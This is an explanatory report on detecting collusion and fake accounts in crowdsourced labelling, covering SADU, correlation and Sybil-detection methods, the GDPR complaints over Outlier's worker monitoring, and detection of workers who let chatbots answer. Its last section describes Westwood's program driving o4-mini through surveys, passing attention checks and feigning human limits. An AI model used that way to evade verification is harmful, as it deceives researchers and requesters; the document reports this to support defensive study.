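3. The average of z₁ is a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−1), or 2a − 1. The average of z₂ is 2b − 1.
4. If the two workers err independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

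average of (answer 1 × answer 2) = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The requester can calculate the left side without knowing any true labels. For four independent accounts, P, Q, R and S, which are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, the averages are:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Q | 0.48 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| R | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.16 |
| S | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1 |

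The diagonal is 1 because an account always agrees with itself. Every other cell is one number for its row multiplied by one number for its column, a pattern called rank one, so PQ × RS must equal PR × QS. Here both are about 0.077. If one person runs R and S and submits the same answers from both, RS rises from 0.16 to 1 and the other cells stay the same. PQ × RS is then 0.48, more than six times PR × QS.

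The workers' accuracies can also be calculated from the table, but two sets of accuracies fit it equally well. For P, PQ × PR / QR equals (2a − 1)², where a is P's accuracy. This is 0.64, so 2a − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and P is right either 90% or 10% of the time. This is the same ambiguity as in the opening example, because reversing every worker's sign leaves the table unchanged.

Hard photographs cause less trouble here than for copying probabilities. If everyone is 90% accurate on half the photographs and guesses on the other half because they are blurred, the average product is 0.32 for every pair, instead of the 0.16 that their overall accuracy of 70% would suggest. But a table with 0.32 in every cell off the diagonal is still rank one, so no pair stands out. Honest workers can break the pattern if only some of them share a habit, for example from the same misleading training.

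Chance is a bigger problem, because with 100 shared photographs each cell is typically off by about 0.1. If two workers with 70% accuracy copy on a fifth of their photographs, their average product rises from 0.16 to 0.33, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a single pair. If twenty accounts all copy this way, they form 190 pairs, and chance is a much less likely explanation for a rise across all of them.

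### Splitting the table into two groups

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) extends this idea to questions with any number of options, K, and to workers with full confusion matrices. It replaces the average product with the rate at which two workers agree. Each honest worker has K² numbers, which are the entries of their confusion matrix adjusted for how common each label is. The agreement rate of two honest workers is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

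Each honest worker's column in the agreement table is therefore a mixture of at most K² basic columns. In geometric terms, the honest columns lie in a low-dimensional subspace, as points might lie on a flat sheet inside a room. The attacker's accounts can coordinate with one another in any way, so their agreement rates needn't fit on that sheet. The method looks for the accounts that do:

1. Calculate the agreement rate of every pair of accounts that share items.
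2. Split the table into a low-rank part, which contains the regular pattern, and a part that is mostly zeros, which absorbs the diagonal and isolated oddities. This step also fills in the cells for pairs that share no items.
3. Try to rebuild each account's column from as few other columns as possible. Honest columns should mostly need other honest columns.
4. Divide the accounts into two groups according to which columns help to rebuild which.
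5. Decide which group is honest. This is either the larger group or the one that contains a worker whom the requester trusts.
6. Combine the suspected group's labels into a single set, count that set as one more worker, and run the Dawid–Skene model on it together with the honest workers' labels.

The last step resembles KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' practice of counting a group as one rater. It keeps any useful information from the suspected accounts but gives them only one combined vote.

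The method needs more than K² honest workers, where K is the number of answer options. That means at least five for questions with two options and at least 26 for questions with five. If the requester has a trusted worker, the attacker's accounts can in principle outnumber the honest ones.

In their main simulation, Traganitis and Giannakis used 60 workers, 5,000 items and three possible labels. Each worker answered about a fifth of the items, so any two workers had about 200 items in common. The attacker's accounts gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the correct answer on the rest. As the attacker's share of accounts grew, the Dawid–Skene model's accuracy quickly fell to about 50%, as expected if the model accepted all the attacker's wrong answers. The new method identified the attacker's accounts almost perfectly. With one trusted worker, it gave more accurate labels than the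 other methods for most attacker shares, including some above half.

They also simulated a better disguise, in which the accounts made independent, human-looking mistakes whenever they weren't lying together. When 30% of accounts did this and lied together on only a few items, the method put every account in one group and detected no attack. The method worked well when the accounts lied together on many items.

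Further tests combined simulated attackers with real honest answers from six datasets, including the blue-bird photographs on which Song and colleagues tested PROCAP. When the attackers lied together on 90% of items and told the truth on the rest, the version with a trusted worker beat every alternative at every attacker share tested. The version that trusted the larger group did about as well until attackers made up half the workforce. Results were more erratic when attackers used the better disguise. On some datasets, accuracy also dipped when attackers made up only 10% of workers, perhaps because the clustering step handles groups of very different sizes badly. This weakness matters in practice because a requester is more likely to face a small group of attackers than one that makes up half the workforce.

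### What anyone can guarantee

Simulations cover only the attacks that the researchers thought of, while a mathematical guarantee can cover every attack of a certain kind if its conditions are met. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Ghosh, Kale and McAfee studied online forums, where a few trusted moderators can't read everything and some of the people who rate posts are unreliable. They used a correlation method to infer which posts were abusive.

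Ibrahim and colleagues derive a method of this kind that compares items instead of workers. Each answer is coded as +1 or −1. For every pair of items, the method multiplies each worker's two answers and adds up the products. If the items have the same true label, the expected total is the sum of (2p − 1)² over all workers, where p is a worker's accuracy. If the labels differ, the expected total is the negative of that sum. For ten workers with 70% accuracy, the totals would average +1.6 and −1.6. The top eigenvector of the table of totals, which captures its main pattern, divides the items into two sets with opposite labels. If the items are forum posts labeled as abusive or not, the forum's own moderators could check a few posts to identify the abusive set.

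*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) reports that Ghosh and colleagues' approach withstands a small, constant fraction of colluders, whatever answers they give. But the result requires the number of answers per item to keep growing as the workforce grows, and it assumes that colluders don't adjust their answers to what honest workers have submitted. A popular forum post may collect hundreds of ratings, but a labelling job with five answers per item is far from meeting the first condition.

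Jagabathula and colleagues assume the attacker can see all the honest answers and has unlimited computing power. They prove that an attacker with *k* accounts can then make them indistinguishable from *k* honest workers, even if the honest workers never make a mistake. For example, suppose two of the attacker's accounts label the same photographs as Ana and Ben, who are honest. The attacker's accounts give the right answer wherever another honest worker has also labelled the photograph, and contradict Ana and Ben wherever nobody else has. The two pairs then have mirror-image records, so a requester can only guess which pair is honest.

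This attack works even if thousands of other honest workers are on the job, so an honest majority overall does not prevent it. It affects only photographs that nobody outside the imitated group has labelled. A requester can therefore reduce the damage by mixing up the assignments, so that no small group of workers is the only one to label many photographs.

### Penalties for disagreement

The same paper proposes two ways to score workers on questions with two possible answers when most workers are honest. Both use only the items on which workers disagree. The simpler one, the soft penalty, divides one penalty point among everyone who answered "butterfly" and another among everyone who answered "moth", then averages each worker's penalties. If four workers say "butterfly" and one says "moth", the four get 0.25 each and the one gets 1.

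Jagabathula and colleagues prove that this works against workers who always give the same label, provided that honest workers are a large enough majority. Simply banning everyone who has only answered "butterfly" could also ban many accurate workers. If 99% of photographs show butterflies and each person labels ten, about 90% of perfectly accurate workers will have answered nothing else.

But a coordinated group can defeat the soft penalty. Imagine a job with 1,000 photographs and 100 honest workers who never make mistakes. Each photograph gets three honest answers, so each worker labels about 30. An attacker adds four accounts that label all 1,000 photographs wrongly. The attacker has less than 4% of the accounts but wins every vote by four to three. The honest workers get an average penalty of 1/3 and the attacker's accounts get 1/4, so removing the workers with the highest penalties removes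 honest workers.

The *hard penalty* gives a whole point to one person on each side of the disagreement, picked to spread the points as evenly as possible. It then adds up each worker's points without averaging. In this example, the four accounts must share 1,000 points, or 250 each, while the 100 honest workers get about 10 each. To bring its accounts below 10 points each, the attacker would have to spread the work over more than 100 accounts, and honest workers would no longer be the majority.

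The paper proves an upper limit on the number of items an attacker can change when labels are weighted by this penalty. The limit is within a constant factor of the best that any method could achieve, but the proof assumes that every honest worker is either always right or guessing at random. Another drawback is that an honest person who does a lot of work will collect more points than a casual worker.

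On five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with these methods improved the accuracy of six standard aggregation methods by 9.8% on average. This is good evidence that the removed workers were harming the labels, but it doesn't show that they were working together, because the methods would also penalize careless people who misunderstood the task.

### SADU: grouping accounts before testing them

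A requester who can afford some test questions doesn't need to assume that most workers are honest. But testing every worker separately is expensive, and a group can recognise the tests by pooling what its members see. SADU, a method by Yuan and colleagues, reduces the cost by grouping accounts first and then testing each group as a whole.

The paper assumes an attacker who wants to be paid without doing the work. The attacker runs many automated accounts that all give the same randomly chosen answer to each question, except that each account sometimes gives a different answer to look less suspicious. The paper's example has five workers and eight questions. Each question has three options (called A, B and C here) and receives three answers. W1 and W2 are honest, and one attacker controls W3, W4 and W5.

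| Question | Truth | W1 (honest) | W2 (honest) | W3 (fake) | W4 (fake) | W5 (fake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | B | B | B | C | – | – |
| Q2 | B | B | B | – | – | C |
| Q3 | C | C | – | A | A | – |
| Q4 | A | A | – | C | C | – |
| Q5 | C | – | C | – | C | C |
| Q6 | A | – | – | A | A | B |
| Q7 | A | A | – | – | B | B |
| Q8 | C | C | – | – | B | B |

W1 is right every time but agrees with the majority on only two of six questions. W4 is mostly wrong but agrees with the majority on all six, so a requester who scored workers by agreement would keep W4 and drop W1. SADU proceeds as follows:

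1. Score the similarity of each pair, with less weight on pairs that share few questions. W3 and W4 agree on all three questions they share and score 0.37. W1 and W2 agree on both of theirs and score 0.26.
2. Merge the most similar pair into a group, then keep merging whichever groups have the highest average similarity. W3 joins W4, and W1 joins W2. W5 then joins W3 and W4, although W5 and W3 disagree on the only question they share, because W5 is similar enough to W4.
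3. Stop when the best remaining merger falls below its cut-off. The two groups left here have an average similarity of −0.20, so they stay apart.
4. Use test questions to score each group. A group gets a test question right if most of its members' answers are right. In the experiments, there were ten test questions, and a group failed if it got fewer than 70% of them right, or 60% on a harder job.
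5. Label the members of a failing group as fake accounts, but leave anyone with fewer than five answers undecided.

The cut-off in step 3 depends on the number of options. With L options, a random answer matches an honest worker's answer with probability 1/L, however accurate the worker is. If a match counts +1 and a mismatch −1, the expected score for this mixed pair is 2/L − 1, which is 0 for two options and −0.5 for four. Two honest workers with 85% accuracy would average about 0.5 in either case. The gap between honest and mixed pairs is twice as wide with four options, which helps to explain why SADU has more trouble with questions that have only two.

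SADU also has an online version for newcomers, who have too few answers for a reliable similarity score. For each question a newcomer answers, every existing group gains a credit if more of its members gave the same answer than a different one, and loses a credit if more of them gave a different one. The limit of one credit per question prevents a newcomer from being placed in a large group because of a single match. After five questions, the newcomer joins the group with the most credits, or starts a new group if every total is negative.

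### How well SADU worked

Yuan and colleagues simulated jobs in which the attacker controlled between 10% and 90% of 100 accounts. SADU found most of the fake accounts throughout this range, but its precision was lowest when there were few of them. Each of the 200 questions received five answers, so two accounts answered only half a question in common on average, and there was little evidence for detecting a small group. Precision and recall remained high even when each fake account departed from the shared answer 30% of the time.

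When 80% of accounts were fake, detection got worse as the researchers divided those accounts among more attackers, up to four. A plain vote meanwhile did better, because the attackers' random answers conflicted with one another.

They also added simulated attackers to three real datasets, in which workers judged film reviews, chose the meaning of a word or identified dog breeds. Once fake accounts exceeded 60% of the total, label accuracy fell sharply. Removing the accounts that SADU flagged brought it almost back to its level without an attack.

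The researchers also found a real attack on a platform called ChinaCrowds. Twelve accounts were answering 300 questions, each with two possible answers, and one attacker controlled seven of the accounts. SADU ran after the first 300 of the 1,500 answers, when ten accounts had taken part. It put seven in the suspicious group, and six of those shared a bank account. It later classified two newcomers correctly after each had answered six questions.

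The bank details are strong evidence that the group SADU found was real, and SADU found it early enough to save most of the money. But the figures imply that the seventh suspect was one of only four honest workers on the job at that point. One case can't establish a false-positive rate. A platform with access to bank details could also have found this group without comparing any answers.

Yuan and colleagues exclude strategic attackers, who work manually to evade the detector. They argue that answers alone can't expose these attackers and that a platform should look at other information, such as user profiles. The exclusion is serious because attackers who recognised the test questions and answered them properly would get all of their accounts through step 4.

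### Defending against attackers who adapt

Wang's doctoral thesis, *Quality control and cost management in crowdsourcing*, covers the case that SADU leaves out, where the attacker still runs automated accounts that share random labels but uses various strategies to avoid detection. The defence disguises the test questions so that the attacker can't identify them, and reduces the influence of both fake accounts and independent workers who label poorly.

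It builds on *truth discovery*, which in this setting means a repeated vote that gives less weight each time to workers who disagreed with the last result. On its own, this rewards a group that wins the vote, as the Dawid–Skene model does. Jin, Gong and colleagues, in *RCTD*, describe how the defence, which they call TDSSA, changes the procedure:

1. Process the job in batches, updating the workers' weights and the inferred labels as answers arrive.
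2. Give every account a Sybil score based on how much its behaviour resembles collusion.
3. Use the scores to decide which accounts receive test questions and which receive ordinary ones.

SADU classifies a whole group as genuine or fake, whereas a Sybil score can indicate partial suspicion. An honest worker who happens to resemble a group can therefore clear themselves by passing the tests. The tests must be disguised because an attacker who recognises them learns how to pass them and, if suspected accounts receive more tests than others, which accounts are under suspicion.

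Jin and colleagues tested TDSSA and SADU against their own method, RCTD, which uses workers' approval rates (the share of their past work that requesters accepted) instead of test questions. RCTD first lowers these rates, more so for workers with short records. Someone with 9 approvals out of 10 gets 0.76, while someone with 180 out of 200 gets 0.86, though both have a raw rate of 90%. It then penalises a weighted vote if ranking workers by weight gives too different an order from ranking them by approval rate. It compares rankings because requesters approve almost everything, which makes the rates themselves too high.

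The researchers added simulated fake accounts to four real datasets of film reviews, dog photographs and two kinds of tweets. This table gives the average accuracy of the final labels. The ordinary weighted vote is a truth-discovery method called CRH, which has no defence against fake accounts.

| Fake accounts | Ordinary weighted vote | TDSSA | RCTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
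| 20% | 86.1% | 87.1% | 89.0% |
| 40% | 69.5% | 83.8% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 54.3% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 43.3% | 79.8% | 76.6% |

When up to 20% of accounts are fake, the undefended vote loses only about three percentage points, so a defence can't help much. Beyond that, TDSSA's advantage grows quickly, and it does best of all when most accounts are fake, probably because its test questions don't depend on who is in the majority. SADU does noticeably better than methods without any defence but worse than TDSSA, and Jin and colleagues blame SADU's all-or-nothing treatment of groups.

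RCTD's lead at lower shares is less convincing because the approval rates were simulated. The researchers derived each honest worker's rate from that worker's real accuracy, plus noise, which made the rates informative by design. RCTD does make better use of the rates than the competing methods, which improved only slightly when given the same rates as starting weights. But real approval rates can be much less informative. Rizoiu and colleagues found workers with ratings of at least 98% who labelled without reading, and someone who rents an account gets an approval rate that another person earned.

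Jin and colleagues also varied how often the fake accounts answered independently instead of sharing an answer, which is one way to avoid detection. The ordinary weighted vote was right 63.9% of the time when the accounts always shared an answer, and 80.3% when they answered independently half the time. TDSSA was right 87.4% of the time in the latter case. An attacker who colludes less to avoid detection therefore does less damage to the labels overall.

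That trade-off offers little protection against data poisoning, because an attacker who wants to change a few chosen labels can coordinate the accounts on those items alone. Traganitis and Giannakis's method detected nothing when simulated attackers behaved in nearly this way. The tests of SADU and RCTD used fake accounts that colluded across the whole job.

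## Identity checks, device records and traces of how people work

Six of the seven accounts that SADU flagged on ChinaCrowds shared a bank account. Answering carefully would not have hidden that link. Platforms hold many records of this kind, from identity documents to the timing of each click. These records are most useful when the answers themselves give little evidence, for example when an attacker lies about only a few chosen items, or when two workers have hardly any items in common.

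The records provide evidence on two separate questions: whether one person controls two accounts, and whether the person who registered an account did the work. A Canadian who rents an account to a tasker in Nairobi may have no other account to link it to, but the wrong person is doing the work. Someone who works through three relatives' accounts raises both problems.

| Signal | What it measures | Can it link two accounts? | Can it show who did the work? |
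|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document and face video | Whether a live face matches a document | Yes, if the platform compares faces across accounts | Only at the moment of the check |
| Phone and payment details | Who can receive messages and money | Yes, if accounts share them | No |
| IP address | Which internet connection the account uses | Weakly | No, but it may reveal a change of country |
| Device fingerprint | Features of the phone or browser | Yes, if the device is distinctive | No, but a new device is a reason to check |
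| Timing, keystrokes and mouse movement | How someone works | Sometimes | Sometimes, given an earlier sample of the same person's work |

### Documents, faces and bank accounts

An identity check can expose an invented person, and a face video makes a stolen document harder to use. Outlier uses an outside company, Persona, for identity checks. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), Scale AI's privacy policy allows both companies to collect selfies, images of identity documents, and audio or video recordings at sign-up and periodically afterwards.

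Repeating the face check helps detect sold accounts, because a buyer who can't reach the original owner will fail the next one. It works less well against rentals, because an owner who gets a share of the wages has a reason to appear on camera when asked. An unannounced check in the middle of a task makes it harder for the owner to be there in time, but it confirms only who was present at that moment.

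Face matching can also link accounts, but searching for a match among many people is much more error-prone than comparing one person with one document. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Outlier has about 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026). If a platform of that size compared a new applicant with everyone registered, it would have a 59% chance of at least one false match.

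A shared bank account is easier to look for and usually better evidence, but it doesn't show who earned the money. A married couple may have a joint account, and a worker without a bank account may use a relative's.

### Addresses and devices that honest people share

An IP address identifies an internet connection, which several people can share. Mechanical Turk, for example, has banned relatives who shared a connection at home. An internet café may have dozens of customers on one connection, and mobile networks often put many subscribers behind a single public address. If 30 honest workers share a mobile address, a rule that flags every shared address will flag all 435 pairs of them. The same rule will miss an organised group that uses a separate residential proxy for each account.

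A device fingerprint is more specific. A browser reveals details such as its version, the screen size, the time zone and the installed fonts, and the combination may be rare enough to identify a computer even after its user has deleted the cookies. But if a university buys fifty identical laptops, their fingerprints may be nearly identical.

Two matching signals can have the same innocent cause, so they shouldn't always count as separate pieces of evidence. For example, if two people use the same machine in an internet café, their accounts will share both an IP address and a device fingerprint. Counting both matches in full would overstate the evidence, just as a majority vote overstates agreement when some labels are copied. A shared bank account would add much more evidence, because using the same café doesn't explain it.

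### Grouping accounts on phones

In *A Sybil-Resistant Truth Discovery Framework for Mobile Crowdsensing* (2019), Lin, Yang and colleagues tested three ways to group accounts by device and behaviour instead of by answers. Workers walked to different places and measured the Wi-Fi signal with their phones. An attacker could take one measurement, or none, and submit data from several accounts.

In the paper's worked example, three accounts belong to honest people and one attacker controls three more. The table shows when each account submitted a measurement.

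| Account | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 10:00:35 | 10:02:42 | 10:10:22 | 10:13:41 |
| 2 (honest) | – | 10:04:15 | 10:06:01 | – |
| 3 (honest) | 10:01:21 | 10:04:05 | – | 10:08:28 |
| 4a (fake) | 10:01:10 | – | 10:15:24 | 10:20:06 |
| 4b (fake) | 10:01:34 | – | 10:16:08 | 10:21:25 |
| 4c (fake) | 10:02:35 | – | 10:17:35 | 10:22:02 |

The attacker reports a strong signal of −50 decibel-milliwatts (dBm) everywhere. At the first location, the honest readings are about −84 and −72 dBm. The attack raises the estimate there by CRH, the weighted vote without a defence, from −84 to −56 dBm.

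*The device method* identifies a phone by tiny manufacturing flaws in its motion sensors. At each sign-in, the user holds the phone still for six seconds while the browser records data from its accelerometer and gyroscope. The method calculates 20 statistics for each of four streams of sensor data, then uses clustering to decide which recordings came from the same phone. In a trial with three phones and five recordings from each, it assigned three of the first phone's recordings to another phone.

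*The task method* compares which places two accounts visited. If T is the number of places that both visited, L the number that only one of them visited, and m the total number of places, their affinity is:

(T − 2L) × (T + L) / m

Two of the fake accounts visited the same three places and no others, so their affinity is 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. Honest account 1 visited those three places and one more, so its affinity with either of them is (3 − 2) × 4/4 = 1.

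The cut-off in the example is also 1. Lin and colleagues report that the method wrongly puts account 1 in the attacker's group. By their formula, account 1 is exactly at the cut-off and has the same affinity with honest account 3. A slightly lower cut-off would therefore also bring account 3 into the group through account 1, although account 3 has little in common with the attacker.

*The trajectory method* also uses the order and times of the visits. It applies dynamic time warping, which stretches two sequences to line them up as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The fake accounts submit within about two minutes of one another at every place they visit, while account 1 reaches the third place five minutes before any of them. The method groups only the three fake accounts together.

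Once it has the groups, the system combines each group's readings into one and gives larger groups a lower starting weight. At the first place, three of the five readings come from the attacker. With the correct grouping, the attacker's combined reading starts with a weight of 0.4 and each honest reading with 0.8, so the first estimate is about −73. The system then adjusts the weights.

### What the experiment found

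Lin and colleagues recruited ten volunteers to measure Wi-Fi at ten places. Eight acted as honest workers, with one account and one phone each. The other two acted as attackers with five accounts each, so ten of the 18 accounts were fake. One attacker used a single phone, and the other used two phones of different models.

All three methods estimated signals more accurately than CRH, and the trajectory method was the most accurate. The task and trajectory methods grouped accounts better when people visited more places, because there was more to compare.

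The device method got worse as activity rose because it usually couldn't tell apart two phones of the same model. This is a serious weakness because three of the eight honest volunteers had the same model as one of the attacker's phones. Lin and colleagues accept such mistakes because the system merges suspicious data instead of deleting it. Banning people on the same evidence would do far more harm.

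The experiment included only eight honest people, too few to show how often any of these methods would wrongly flag someone on a large platform. It also assumes that attackers can't tamper with their phones or fake submission times.

### From phones to computers

The motion-sensor method doesn't work on ordinary desktop computers because they lack the sensors. A browser fingerprint can replace it, but identical computers cause the same problem as identical phones.

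Whether the task method transfers depends on who chooses the tasks. If the platform assigns items at random, a large overlap between two honest workers is luck. If workers choose, the overlap may show that one person is steering several accounts to the same items, or that honest people were online at the same time. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes how Outlier releases tasks in batches that many workers can see at once, and the first to click on a task gets it.

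Timing evidence transfers best to crowd labeling. Someone who answers an item and then enters the same answer from two more accounts may repeatedly leave the same short gaps between the accounts' submissions. These gaps are more informative than start times, because many honest workers start together when a new batch is posted.

A person who works through several accounts may also have to use them one at a time. If two independent workers are each active in a random half of the hours, the chance that they never work in the same hour over 20 hours is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But two sisters who share a laptop also have to take turns, and their accounts will have the same address and device fingerprint.

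### Keystrokes, mouse movements and speed

A simple script may answer before anyone could have read the question, or pause for nearly the same time between clicks. A record of keystrokes can show whether someone typed an explanation or pasted it whole. Typing rhythm (how long a person holds each key and waits before pressing the next) can also suggest that somebody else has taken over an account, but there is little typing to compare when the job is clicking one of seven options.

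Honest workers can produce all these signs. A blind person who uses a screen reader may work entirely from the keyboard, so a rule that treats missing mouse movements as a sign of automation would flag that person. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, which looks like pasting. A new keyboard or an injured hand changes someone's typing rhythm.

How fast people work also depends on the terms of the job. The Outlier workers Carrer writes about usually had around twenty minutes per task, and their pay was halved if they took longer. "Clara", a former worker, rushed because other people would otherwise take the remaining tasks. A fast answer from someone in her position is weak evidence of a bot. Software can also imitate human pauses, so a record that looks human doesn't prove that a person did the work.

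When workers are monitored continuously, even a very low error rate can flag many honest ones. On some projects, Outlier takes an image of the worker's screen about once a minute, according to Popular AI's description of the company's August 2026 screen-monitoring notice. Someone who works 20 hours a week would generate about 1,200 images. If automated checks wrongly flagged one image in 10,000, and the errors were independent, about 11% of honest workers on that schedule would be flagged each week.

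That error rate is invented, and Scale AI's reply to the recent complaints didn't include a real one. Scale could measure the real rate by confirming the identity and work of a few hundred people in person, asking them to use the platform normally, and counting how many its system flagged. The group should include people who use assistive software, share a computer or work over a mobile network, because an overall average could hide a high error rate among them.

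### Five complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of one Outlier worker, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It announced them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single authority takes the lead.

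The complaints concern trackers on workers' devices, repeated face checks, and Scale AI's alleged failure to answer requests for personal data.

The Dutch complaint relies on a record of one worker's network traffic from 22 May 2026. EconoTimes reports that the record showed connections to trackers associated with seven services, including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input, and sent network requests every few seconds.

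Much of the technical evidence comes from DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses software for gig workers. According to Carrer, their report of 15 October draws on 35 interviews and identifies 16 tracking tools. Reuters saw references to as many as 19 trackers in the complaints. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which cites Reuters, DiPLab found that the recorded activity could be turned into a video of an entire work session.

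*AI Workers’ rights litigation*, by Le Bonniec and Casilli, describes a project designed from the start to support legal action, beginning with interviews, continuing with a technical analysis and ending with litigation. That aim is a reason to seek independent confirmation, which regulators can get by recording the traffic from an Outlier session themselves. The keystroke allegation has a precedent in the United States, where Clarkson Law Firm accused Scale AI of using software that monitored workers' time and "every keystroke". That accusation also came from lawyers opposing the company, so it doesn't prove the allegation.

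The researchers say Outlier passed data to other companies without properly informing workers or getting their valid, explicit consent. The complaints describe the face checks as invasive, repeated without explanation and contrary to EU rules on biometric data. They also say four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer. noyb wants the regulators to fine Scale AI and examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

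### Scale AI's reply

On 28 October, Scale AI told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson described the screen recorder as a separate tool that contributors on some projects switch on themselves. According to Popular AI, the company also said that it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

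Scale AI says in its screen-monitoring notice that its legal basis for using this tool under the GDPR is its "legitimate interests", not consent. This basis requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers may refuse monitoring, but then they can't start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it. Even if a regulator decided that such consent isn't freely given, it would therefore still have to judge the screen recorder on other grounds.

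Scale AI also says in the notice that the recorder can't capture the webcam, the microphone, or keystrokes that don't appear on the screen. These limits don't address the complaints about Fullstory and the other trackers, which are different software.

As of 3 November 2026, no regulator had found any wrongdoing. noyb gave no date for a decision.

### Whether the monitoring is justified

The best argument for monitoring how people work is that other checks miss things. A document check at sign-up can't show who uses the account afterwards, and comparing answers requires workers who have labelled many of the same items. A record of how someone works can raise suspicion about a single account, even if nobody else has labelled the same items. Clients may also have good reason to keep an unreleased model confidential, and a company that pays by the hour needs some record of time. Employers elsewhere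 make a similar case, and GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a report by the US government's audit office, accepts that such tools can give employers information that helps them improve their operations.

This argument doesn't apply to everything Outlier is accused of collecting. An advertising tracker that shows LinkedIn which page a worker has open does not obviously help Scale AI catch a rented account. Scale AI's privacy policy, as Popular AI describes it, also allows sharing personal information with social-media and advertising networks for marketing, which is separate from preventing fraud.

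Even tools that serve security collect more than they need. A screenshot may contain a private message from someone who has never used Outlier. Verification data may stay on file for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction. Monitoring can also encourage evasion. Fox (2024), in a study based on Reddit posts and interviews, found that workers responded to opaque monitoring partly with "technological hacks". If honest workers do this to protect their privacy, their records become harder to distinguish from those of cheats.

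The Human Technology Institute (2026) tries to separate reasonable monitoring from unreasonable surveillance, and for Outlier it makes sense to judge each tool separately. Checking whether several accounts share a bank account uses data that the company needs anyway. Repeated face checks could plausibly help to stop people selling accounts, but they involve sensitive data, and an owner who cooperates with the buyer can defeat them. Recording everyone's screen needs a stronger justification, such as evidence that it catches fraud missed by simpler checks, and Scale AI's reply contained no such evidence.

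Workers also need a way to contest a mistake. According to the notice, an automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, and in severe cases one image is enough. Scale AI deletes ordinary screen images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. Deleting them protects workers' privacy, but it may also remove the images from before and after the suspicious one, which could have shown that the worker was doing the task honestly.

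## Detecting workers who let a language model answer

A worker can pass every identity check, work from a personal laptop, and still paste each question into a chatbot and submit the reply. The requester then gets a plausible answer without the human judgement it paid for. Comparing bank details or devices across accounts won't expose this worker, who has only one account.

Older bots were easier to catch. A script that clicks at random fails test questions, and one that always picks the first option has a confusion matrix with identical rows. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, the best practice until recently was to ask people to justify their answers in writing, because researchers expected to spot a bot's sentences easily. But a language model can write a sensible justification and pass an attention check, a question that tells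 the reader to pick a particular answer. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch people who were inattentive or had misunderstood.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested a program that sends each survey question to OpenAI's o4-mini, along with an invented person's age, income and education, and enters the reply with human-like delays. The program failed only 10 of 6,000 attention checks. Some surveys also try to catch software by setting tasks that models can do and most people can't, such as writing code in Fortran. Westwood had instructed the model to imitate human limitations, and the program declined 97.7% of these tasks.

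The experiment is good evidence that attention checks don't keep such software out, but it can't show how many workers use the software. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, add that completing one survey is much easier than opening an account on a platform, passing its checks and building up a normal history. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question, but the distinction is sound. It is less reassuring when a real person with an established account starts using the software.

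### Shared errors without any contact

Unlike colluders, strangers who use the same chatbot share answers without knowing it. If the model mistakes a moth in a photograph for a butterfly, everyone who pastes in that photograph may submit "butterfly". If three of the five workers who label each item do this, they decide every majority vote, as one person with three accounts would, but they have different homes, devices, bank accounts and working hours.

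Workers who use different models aren't fully independent either. The nine language models in Kohli's study made overlapping errors even though they came from seven families. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 label the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations. The two models' labels had an F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.62 with each other, but only 0.47 and 0.44 with the majority vote of human annotators.

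A detector that looks for similar answers may therefore flag workers who have never met as a colluding group. A requester could then wrongly accuse them of conspiring, when their answers are similar because they came from the same language model.

### How many workers do it

The estimate of up to 46% on Mechanical Turk comes from a small experiment at EPFL, a Swiss university. Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed and on 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT.

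The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries, or 46%, as more likely than not to be model-written. It gave 15 of them, or 33%, a probability of at least 98%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 31% to 61% for the higher estimate and from 20% to 45% for the lower. Records of workers' typing give the classifier some support, since it rated as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. But people find summarising laborious and ChatGPT does it easily, so workers could use it much less for a task that takes one click.

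Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific in July 2023 and estimated that language models had written 33% to 35% of the summaries (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023).

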